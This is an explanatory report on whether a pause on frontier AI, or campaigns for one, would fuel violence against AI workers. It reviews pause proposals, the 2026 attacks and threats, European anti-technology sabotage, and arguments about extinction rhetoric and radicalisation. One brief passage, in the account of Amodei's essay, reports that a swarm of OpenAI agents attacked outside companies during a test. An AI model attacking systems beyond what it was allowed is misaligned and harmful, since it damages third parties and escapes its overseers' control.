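# Would a temporary pause on frontier AI development fuel violence against people who work in AI?

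## What is the worry, and what kind of pause is meant?

A pause on frontier AI is a time-limited halt to the training or release of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies could adopt one voluntarily, or a law could require it. Campaigners and some researchers have asked for a pause since 2023, mostly because they think companies are improving these systems faster than anyone can make them safe. In 2026 a public dispute arose over whether a pause, or the campaign to get one, would make attacks on people who work in AI more likely. Critics of the campaigns fear it would. Campaigners reply that frightened people need something lawful to do, and that ignoring them is more dangerous.

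The dispute became urgent in April 2026, when a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Two days later Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". "Doomers" is a nickname for people who warn that very advanced AI could end in catastrophe. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, other users replied that AI executives have often given similar warnings.

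In July, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that violent threats against AI companies were rising. Calls for restraint grew over the same months, and many came from inside the industry. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement about slowing down, and in September the head of Anthropic published his own plan. By autumn, many of the people who might be targets of the violence had themselves asked for some kind of slowdown, or at least for the means to make one possible.

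### What a pause would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to Lawfare, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act spare smaller developers by setting a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. AI workers are the staff of organisations that develop AI, including researchers, executives and security guards.

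Developers make a frontier model in a training run, a very large computation in which the model learns from data, and later release it as a product. A pause could apply to either step. The best-known proposal, from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, applied only to training. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that companies could keep running systems already on the market. It suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of a model's power, so that a pause could cover only runs above some threshold.

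Staff would also have kept working. The institute wanted companies to spend the time writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would then audit. Under a pause of this kind, offices would stay open and executives would keep their jobs. Someone angry about being replaced by a chatbot, or about a data centre near his home, would still have the same grievance when the pause began.

### Who has asked for what

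The modern history of pause proposals begins with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

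The letter inspired a protest movement. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how PauseAI grew into a network of local chapters, with the Future of Life Institute as its largest single funder, and how a separate American organisation arose under Holly Elmore. PauseAI wants a halt to what it calls dangerous frontier AI and rejects lawbreaking as a tactic. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, two activists who disagreed with PauseAI about lawbreaking, started Stop AI in 2024; Elmore told Goldman that she had "kicked them out". Stop AI took up civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and without violence. Scholars of protest call the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or aims than the rest its radical flank, and Stop AI's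 tactics fit that definition. The group's present leaders say they are committed to nonviolence.

The employees' statement of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", was much milder. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, all at companies building frontier models. A day later, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found senior people on the list, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the United States government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down then. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them,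 told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI endorsed the idea in similarly conditional terms, writing that frontier development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, though still not as far as a halt. Companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, argued Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that work on safety can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies during a test. His plan had three steps:

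- independent evaluators inside each frontier company, with access like that of employees;
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries;
- an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so they could not have used the extra months well. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also proposed laws that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

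Much of the public encountered a blunter version of Amodei's essay. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, wrote that Amodei favoured government-enforced pacing "or a full-on pause", and some campaigners also thought the industry's leaders were calling for a pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, however, made clear that he was not asking for an outright halt. If public appeals do affect unstable people, their understanding of the appeal probably matters more than the essay's wording.

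At least one proposal from the same weeks was much harsher than a pause. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, with prison terms of 20 years for anyone working on it. The ban would have no end date and would make some AI workers criminals. None of the other proposals would do that, so an argument that campaigns cast AI workers as wrongdoers applies more strongly to the Sanders draft than to a six-month halt in training.

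### Four things that people run together

A pause in force is an actual halt to development. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 after security incidents, although Fortune (2026) noted that both were reportedly also working on more powerful models. Nobody has yet tried a pause across all the frontier companies, so claims about its effect on violence are forecasts.

A call for a pause is public advocacy for such a halt, and it can go on for years without succeeding. Nearly everything people said about incitement after April 2026 was about these calls.

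An extinction warning is a public claim that advanced AI may kill all or most of humanity. It often accompanies a call for a pause, but people also make each without the other. The 2023 letter called for a pause without using the word "extinction"; its signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation. Some people who think AI could kill everyone continue to build it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that workers at the big companies "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had more than 70 million views, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Others in the industry think the warnings are baseless. Jensen Huang,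 who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears "made up", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*.

Much of the hostility to AI has nothing to do with extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future impact, generally because of nearer concerns such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. Residents object to data centres over noise and electricity bills. In July, Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described the push for a data-centre moratorium as "going mainstream" among House Democrats. Such a moratorium is easy to confuse with a frontier pause, but it stops construction, including for ordinary products, and a company with enough computers already running could keep training models while it was in force.

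Some critics who hold these other grievances distrust the extinction warnings. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher interviewed in Kokal's *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight*, suspected that companies might prefer talk of catastrophe to talk of surveillance, environmental damage and the exploitation of workers in poorer countries. Fight for the Future, the digital rights group that published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), has campaigned for years against AI in surveillance and warfare. Its director, Evan Greer, wanted strict regulation but did not trust the "self-interested billionaires" who were asking for restraint. An attack by someone who shared only these grievances would be evidence of anger at AI companies, but very weak evidence about the effects of a pause campaign.

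### What counts as violence, and what might cause it

Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to accept or commit violence for a cause. Far more people accept violence than commit it. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against public officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. This finding is about acceptance, so it doesn't predict how many people will commit violence.

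The acts also differ. A threat says that someone will come to harm, but many people who make threats never act on them. Property damage, such as breaking an office's doors, may endanger nobody. An attack on a person aims to injure or kill. Setting fire to an occupied house is both property damage and an attack on a person, and police and prosecutors treat it as both. A campaign could plausibly increase the number of angry messages without changing the number of attacks, so a rise in angry messages is weak evidence of a rise in attacks.

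Anti-technology extremism is the view that technology must be destroyed, by violence if necessary. It does not include support for regulation or a pause. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who has written a book on the subject, told Goldman that people too easily conflate such support with extremism.

Five causal claims compete in the debate:

1. The call for a pause marks AI workers as villains, and a few listeners conclude that they may harm them.
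2. The call gives frightened people a lawful way to act, so fewer of them turn to violence.
3. A pause in force calms the fear, because people can see that somebody has acted on it.
4. A pause that fails, or that ends while the danger remains, provokes anger in those who had put their hopes in it.
5. Fear of AI causes both the calls and the violence, so the two rise together although neither produces the other.

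Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, comes closest to making the claim about villains. She told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence. But her complaint is about extinction warnings, and it would apply equally to an executive who issues the warning and opposes a pause. To blame the demand for a pause, someone would also have to argue that it adds danger that the warning alone would not create.

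Campaigners rely on the outlet argument, the claim that lawful campaigns and responsive policy reduce violence by giving people an effective peaceful way to act. PauseAI argued in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* that without organised, peaceful movements there would be isolated and desperate individuals, with nobody near them to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Lubrano made a related point about governments and companies. He said the Luddites, English textile workers of the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody had heard their concerns about machinery, and that ignoring such concerns today can fuel resentment. Much of the outlet argument depends on whether peaceful action is effective. A campaign that wins nothing for years may restrain its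 members through friendship and discipline, or it may persuade some of them that peaceful methods do not work.

Each of these claims compares what happens with a pause or campaign to what would have happened without it. Several could be true at once. The same march might harden one man's hatred of a chief executive and keep fifty others in a group whose leaders forbid violence, and the safety of AI workers depends on the net effect. Finding an attacker's name on a campaign's mailing list would not establish that effect. He might have joined because he was already frightened, and police records don't include the people the campaign held back from violence.

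## What attacks and threats have there been, and what moved the people behind them?

The record of violence against people who work in AI is short, and most of it dates from 2026. McCabe (2026) reviewed it that October in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Two attacks in the United States met the CSIS definition of terrorism, according to a summary in the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). Both took place in the same week of April, and neither killed anyone. One was the firebombing at Sam Altman's home, and the other was a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis councilman, where the attacker left a note opposing data centres.

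Other events are harder to classify. They include a threat that kept OpenAI's staff indoors, a shot fired from a car near Altman's home, violent messages sent to AI companies over one summer, and years of sabotage, mostly in Europe, by people with different complaints about technology. These cases are relevant to the dispute about a pause only if the people responsible feared extinction or were connected to a pause campaign, and in most of them there is no sign of either.

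### A threat to OpenAI's staff, November 2025

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place after it learned of a threat to harm them. The suspect was Sam Kirchner, one of the two activists who had started Stop AI the year before. Stop AI announced it had expelled him. By its account, Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member who would not give him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence. The group said the victim feared he would get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies, and that it had told the police about this fear. On the morning of the 21st, members found his home unlocked and Kirchner gone.

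No attack on OpenAI followed. The account comes from people who had just fallen out with Kirchner, and no trial is known to have tested it. But of all the cases here, this one is the hardest to blame on an outsider, because Kirchner had helped to found a campaign against AI. Belonging to it didn't keep him from frightening his colleagues, but it did mean that he had people close enough to go to the police, as they say they did, which someone who broods alone does not have.

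### The shooting in Indianapolis, 6 April 2026

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. A note left behind read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, the city's Metropolitan Development Commission had approved a zoning change for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Residents had objected to the project over pollution and its water and electricity use, while Gibson had publicly supported it.

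The police called the shooting a targeted attack, and the FBI joined the investigation. Exame reported in late October that police had made no arrest. Without a suspect, the only evidence of motive is the note and the timing, which both suggest the same motive. Neither suggests a fear of extinction or an interest in frontier models, and Gibson is a local politician who does not work in AI.

### The firebombing at Altman's home, 10 April 2026

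Four days later, at about 3:37 in the morning, a man threw a firebomb at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about five o'clock, a man arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at the scene. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleged, based on surveillance footage, that Moreno-Gama was the man in both places.

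Most of the public evidence about Moreno-Gama's motive comes from a document that officers say they found on him. Villalobos described the document as having three parts. In the first, the writer claimed to have killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed people who run or invest in AI companies. The second was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he lived. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the writer called for the killing of AI executives and investors and asked others to join his movement. Moreno-Gama allegedly emailed a version of the document to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

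If he wrote it, he feared that AI would end humanity and blamed particular people for it. The passages Villalobos quoted don't mention a pause, either as a demand or as a disappointed hope. So the document is better evidence that extinction warnings can feed violence than that calls for a pause can. But an affidavit of this kind contains only what is needed to justify an arrest, so the full document could show more.

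Other evidence of his views is less certain. Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026) reported that he wrote a Substack newsletter arguing that AI may lead to human extinction, and that he took his Instagram name from the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Lubrano (2026) wrote in *War Against Technology*, a survey of recent incidents, that Moreno-Gama had previously called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. If Lubrano is right, Moreno-Gama modeled the attack partly on a killing that had nothing to do with AI.

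### His contact with the campaigns

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack. In that time he posted 34 messages, by PauseAI's count. The organisation said that none contained an explicit call to violence, though moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He held no role, went to no events and took part in no campaigns. PauseAI banned him when it learned of the attack. A moderator began to delete his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped once colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

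PauseAI has an interest in playing down its connection to Moreno-Gama, but its account is specific enough for investigators to check, and the charges against him don't depend on any link to the group. He had also asked a question on Stop AI's forum, so he had some contact with both of the best-known campaigns.

His lawyer, deputy public defender Diamond Ward, described him as closer to peaceful activism than PauseAI did. She said that he "has been publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). If both descriptions are accurate, he was a frightened young man who agreed with the aims of a lawful movement but took almost no part in its work. Critics can say that the movement made him afraid, and campaigners can say that he was never involved enough for it to restrain him. Choosing between these accounts would require knowing what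 he believed before he joined the server and when he first thought of violence, and neither is public.

### The charges and the defence

Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The "firearm" is the incendiary device, which federal law counts as one. California prosecutors brought eight further charges. These include two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*.

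The two attempted murder counts concern Altman and a security guard at his home. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The guard has had little public attention, but if the prosecutors are right, the attacker tried to kill someone who was working a night shift and had no say in what OpenAI builds.

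The federal charges do not include terrorism. KIOS quoted United States Attorney Craig Missakian as saying authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". In the Justice Department's release, his full sentence makes this conditional on evidence that Moreno-Gama acted to change public policy or to coerce officials. The release also includes the usual reminder that he is presumed innocent.

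At his first court appearance, on 14 April, his lawyer, Ward, told reporters that the case was "a property crime at best" and that he had been in an acute mental health crisis. The judge called him a danger to the public and kept him in custody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward has also said he has a history of autism and mental illness. Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, replied that there was no evidence of mental health problems and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be".

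On 5 May Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges (Rodriguez, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, Associated Press, 2026). The judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation. By 8 July the court had heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that the defence was not asking for diversion at that stage. Ward now said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. In late October Exame reported that Moreno-Gama had also pleaded not guilty to the federal charges, and mentioned no trial or verdict.

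Jenkins and Ward could both be partly right. A psychotic person can still plan a journey and write down his reasons, and delusions often draw on what people around him are talking about. If Ward is right about the psychosis, the case is weaker evidence of how an ordinary frightened listener reacts to extinction warnings. It would still matter for the safety of AI workers, because warnings that reach millions of people will reach some who are psychotic.

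The police also looked into whether he had help. They wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). He spent that night in Redding, in northern California, for reasons the authorities have not explained, and then returned to San Francisco. After the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a hotel room registered to him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and CSIS found no organisation behind the attack.

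### The shot on 12 April and the threats of the summer

Early on the Sunday after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving vehicle outside Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. The police recovered several guns and arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge (firing a gun carelessly), according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco*. No motive connected with AI has come to light. On the public evidence, only the firebombing belongs in a count of anti-AI violence, even though the two events happened within three days.

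In July, a Wall Street Journal article by Ellis, Elinson and Li described threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The threats matter because they reached people other than chief executives, but they are the least informative evidence about motive in the record. Someone who sends an abusive message may fear extinction, have lost work to a chatbot, or enjoy frightening people, and nobody can tell which unless the police trace the sender. The companies were also far more prominent in 2026 than a year earlier, which by itself would bring them more abuse of every kind.

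CSIS's review came out on 22 October, so it does not cover the last weeks of 2026. Calls for restraint had been loud since the employees' statement appeared in July, and CSIS recorded no further attack that met its definition between then and the review. This is only mildly reassuring, because at a rate of two attacks in roughly ten months, three months without an attack would occur by chance about half the time.

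### Sabotage in Europe

Most recent violence against technology has targeted property. Lubrano, the University of Bath researcher, collected cases from both sides of the Atlantic. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the building site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France. It accused the owner, Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, saying the company works with makers of AI weapons and surveillance systems for Gaza and border control. In January 2026 an attack on power cables in Berlin cut electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network that has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, claimed responsibility and said it was acting against the fossil fuel industry and the electricity demand of AI data centres.

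On 7 April, in the same week as the two American attacks, anarchist cells used incendiary devices at the building site of a university technology centre in Pisa and at electrical facilities around Bourges, in central France, that supply arms factories. The cells denounced the link between research and war in both claims of responsibility. On 3 April police in Rome had arrested a 26-year-old whom they accused of preparing terrorist acts. He ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and allegedly wanted to destroy modern technological society.

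None of these people or groups is known to have wanted a pause in frontier training. The saboteurs describe a ruined natural world or a society run like a prison. They were attacking power lines and factories on those grounds well before the open letter of 2023, and a halt to training would not remove the cameras, weapons and power stations they object to. A loose definition could still count them among those who fear extinction, since Lubrano finds an apocalyptic streak in anti-technology extremism generally, whose followers see technology as a threat to the existence of humanity and the planet.

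In spring 2025, an appeal on anarchist blogs led to attacks on Tesla dealerships in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin and Dresden, while large peaceful protests were under way over Elon Musk's role in the American government. Lubrano says the overlap blurred the line between protest and violence. Anarchists had already sabotaged Tesla's German factory in 2024, so the 2025 protests cannot have given them the idea, although public anger may have made 2025 seem a good moment to try again.

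### Attacks on researchers and executives before the AI boom

People who hate technology were attacking researchers and executives decades before anyone proposed to pause frontier AI. Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, sent and planted bombs in the United States from 1978 to 1996, killing three people and injuring 23. He is still popular in several extremist circles, and he allegedly inspired the man arrested in Rome.

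In 2011 a network called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico, according to Lubrano. The group believes wild nature must be defended against civilisation. It has claimed 48 attacks but seems to have become less active in recent years. In 2017 a parcel bomb reached the home of the head of Codelco, Chile's state copper company. In Italy, the Informal Anarchist Federation wounded the chief executive of a nuclear engineering group in 2012.

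These cases are worse than any AI-related attack or threat recorded so far, and in one of them the victim was a researcher, not the head of a company. They show that some people will kill scientists over technology without any mass campaign to encourage them, but we can't tell from them whether a campaign would have produced more such people or fewer.

### The cases by motive and target

The table groups the main cases by the motive the attacker stated or the authorities allege. The European and older cases are a selection from Lubrano's longer list.

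| Motive | Case | Target | Harm | Suspect and legal position | Tie to a pause or stop campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of advanced AI | Threat, San Francisco, November 2025 | OpenAI staff | None | Sam Kirchner suspected; no charge known | Co-founded Stop AI, which expelled him |
| Fear of advanced AI | Firebombing and threats, San Francisco, 10 April 2026 | Altman, a guard, OpenAI's headquarters | Fire at a gate; no injuries | Daniel Moreno-Gama charged; pleaded not guilty | 34 messages on PauseAI's server; a question to Stop AI's forum |
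| Data centres | Shooting, Indianapolis, 6 April 2026 | Councilman Ron Gibson | 13 shots at a door; no deaths | No arrest by late October 2026 | None known |
| Unknown | Shot from a vehicle, San Francisco, 12 April 2026 | Unclear; outside Altman's home | No injuries | Two arrested on suspicion of negligent discharge | None known |
| Unknown, probably mixed | Threats reported in July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI staff | Threats only | Not known | Not known |
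| Surveillance and war | Arson, Meudon, November 2025 | Data centre building site | Property damage | Anarchist cell claimed it | None known |
| Environment and energy use | Sabotage, Berlin, January 2026 | Power cables | 45,000 homes without power | Vulkangruppe claimed it | None known |
| War research | Arson, Pisa and Bourges area, 7 April 2026 | Building site, electrical facilities | Property damage | Anarchist cells claimed it | None known |
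| Rejection of modern technology | Alleged plot, Rome, April 2026 | Major institutions | None | 26-year-old arrested | None known |
| Rejection of modern technology | Bombings, United States, 1978–1996 | Researchers, executives and others | 3 killed, 23 injured | Theodore Kaczynski, convicted | No such campaign existed |
| Rejection of modern technology | Killing, Mexico, 2011 | Nanotechnology scientist | 1 killed | Attributed to Individualists Tending Towards the Wild | No such campaign existed |

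Two of the eleven cases involve a fear of what advanced AI itself might do. Ordinary AI workers were targets in three: the threat of November 2025, the summer threats, and the alleged attack of 10 April, which included a threat against everyone in OpenAI's building. No AI worker is known to have been physically injured in any of the cases since November 2025. The proportions aren't rates, because several rows cover more than one event. Kaczynski's bombings went on for 18 years, and the July threats are an unknown number of messages.

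Critics of the campaigns can point to the last column, which shows that in both cases involving fear of advanced AI, the suspect had been in contact with a group that wants to halt its development. Some contact is to be expected whatever effect the groups have, because people who are terrified of AI have few other groups to turn to and anyone can join a public server. But Kirchner's tie was much deeper than a few messages, so his case is stronger evidence for the critics than Moreno-Gama's.

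### What CSIS concluded

CSIS defines terrorism as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and to advance a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider audience. This leaves out threats that nobody carries out, and most sabotage, because saboteurs who cut power lines rarely mean to kill anyone. Whether the two April attacks qualify depends on what the attackers intended. Moreno-Gama's lawyer denies that he wanted to harm anyone, and the Gibson case has no suspect. CSIS's reading of the attackers' intent is reasonable, since someone who fires 13 shots at the door of an occupied house can expect to kill, but no court has yet confirmed it in either case.

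The researchers thought that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism in the United States, but they did not think it had become one on any scale. They found no connection between the two attackers, no organisation directing attacks and no series of independent attackers inspiring one another. In their view, most resistance to AI remains peaceful.

Some hostility has been milder and more confused. By early September 2026 vandals had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's number-plate cameras, which use AI to recognise vehicles. In Michigan and Texas, members of white supremacist organisations had combined opposition to data centres with antisemitic messages. Extremists who already have an enemy may add AI to their complaints. The variety of grievances also makes the threat harder to assess, because no single cause unites people who object to surveillance, military AI, job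 losses or the risk of extinction.

Several developments would make CSIS more worried:

- signs of coordination between attackers;
- new attackers who copy the methods or targets of earlier ones;
- open support for violence in extremist communities, or groups organised to carry it out;
- a spreading belief that protests and elections cannot stop the technology.

The last of these bears most directly on the argument about a pause. CSIS pointed to South Africa, where members of the African National Congress formed an armed wing in 1961, after the police had crushed the protest at Sharpeville and the government had banned the organisation. The comparison with AI politics is weak in one important respect, because opponents of AI in the United States can vote, demonstrate and sue. CSIS noted that political parties and civic groups have taken up many of their concerns, which may reduce the incentive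 to use violence. It urged the authorities to watch for the warning signs without treating peaceful opposition as evidence of radicalisation.

### Is the violence growing?

Lubrano, writing in May, was more alarmed than CSIS would be in October. He saw "an ongoing escalation" and expected sabotage to continue, perhaps with others following the example of Altman's attacker and attacking prominent people. They differed partly because CSIS examined terrorism in the United States, while Lubrano included arson and sabotage across Europe, where such attacks are more common. He agreed that the incidents did not form a coordinated international campaign, and thought the attackers were independently coming to choose similar targets.

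Lubrano acknowledged that no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism exists, so it is difficult to say whether the number of attacks is rising. Existing databases list such attacks under broader headings such as "left-wing", "anarchist" or "radical environmentalist", and miss some altogether. Europol, the European Union's police agency, attributed 36 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025, including failed and foiled ones, to left-wing and anarchist groups, compared with 26 per cent in 2024 and 46 per cent in 2023. Those figures show no steady trend, and they don't show how many of the attackers were targeting technology.

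Lubrano wants researchers to recode the existing databases. This could reveal a rise that the old categories had hidden, or so many forgotten attacks from the 2010s that 2026 no longer looks unusual. Until someone does it, any claim that pause campaigns have increased violence lacks a reliable baseline.

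## How might talk of a pause lead someone to violence?

There is no reliable count of past attacks, so nobody can show statistically that campaigns for a pause have made violence more common. Critics instead describe how one listener might go from hearing a warning to throwing a firebomb. He hears that AI will probably kill everyone, and that it will happen within a few years. He learns who is building it. He is young, anxious or alone, and nobody talks him out of his fear. Eventually he decides that it is up to him to stop those people. Critics have mostly described only parts of this sequence, and they disagree about which part causes the violence.

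### Who makes the argument

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the *AI Panic* newsletter, said in April 2026 that talk of extinction, not worries about jobs or the environment, had radicalised Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man charged with firebombing Sam Altman's home. She wanted a wider discussion of how such talk "radicalizes the most vulnerable individuals", according to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*. She had read some of his Discord posts and saw in them "a long radicalization process", according to Wright's *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026). She also thought PauseAI and Stop AI could radicalise people. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) quotes her asking how long "the people fueling AI panic expect to avoid responsibility".

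Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on X that the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd" was out of control and getting worse. He thought it had always had the potential to cause violence, and that this now seemed to be "no longer hypothetical".

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, was vaguer. On 14 April he told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him more fully. He complained about two extremes, one that promises everyone a beach house and a life of painting watercolours, and the "doomers", who he said have a dark view of humanity. He didn't mention a pause in these remarks, and his remedy was for the industry to explain the benefits of AI better.

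Critics were making this complaint before the attacks. Soon after the open letter of March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the danger of extinction from AI, wrote in Time magazine that "everyone will die" if companies went ahead, and demanded that they shut everything down (*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, 2023). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of that fear, recalls in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that opponents accused Yudkowsky of threatening violence because he wanted governments to enforce a ban. According to readers commenting on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, accused Yudkowsky of scaring teenagers in a Twitter argument around the same time.

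That October, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warned that ideas centred on extreme catastrophe "can become dangerous if stretched to their logical extremes". Its example was a dogmatic believer who would sacrifice the well-being of people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. In December, Weiss-Blatt published an article on the theme, which *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* cites as "2023: The Year of AI Panic". Warnings made before an attack deserve more credit than those made afterwards, but these early critics seem to have worried more about misery and fanaticism in general than about firebombs at executives' homes.

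### Deadlines and culprits

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes the fullest case that frightening talk can weaken people's restraint against violence. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk, which makes them readier to support or commit extreme acts. One example is the Islamic State, which used a vision of the last days to create urgency and to justify brutality that ordinary morality forbids. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. None of the six is known to have died for working on AI, so the group is a better example of apocalyptic belief accompanying violence than of a campaign against developers.

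Such beliefs rarely lead to violence. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly a hundred million adults, and almost none of them have attacked anybody over it.

Critics could reply that predictions of AI catastrophe are different because they come with a timetable and a short list of companies. Someone who expects the Last Judgement has no executive to attack, but someone who fears AI might think hurting one would help prevent the catastrophe. In the trailer for a recent documentary about AI, a speaker says he knows people in the field who "don't expect their children to make it to high school". A deadline that close makes years of petitions and elections look useless and, at least to someone who takes it literally, makes waiting feel like complicity.

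The list of companies matters because a listener who fears only an event has nobody to attack. Mowshowitz thinks some campaigners go wrong by blaming people. He asked those who share his fear to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they think the words are accurate, and to stop saying the companies had brought violence on themselves. He did not object to saying that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, which he regards as a claim about cause and effect that does not assign moral blame.

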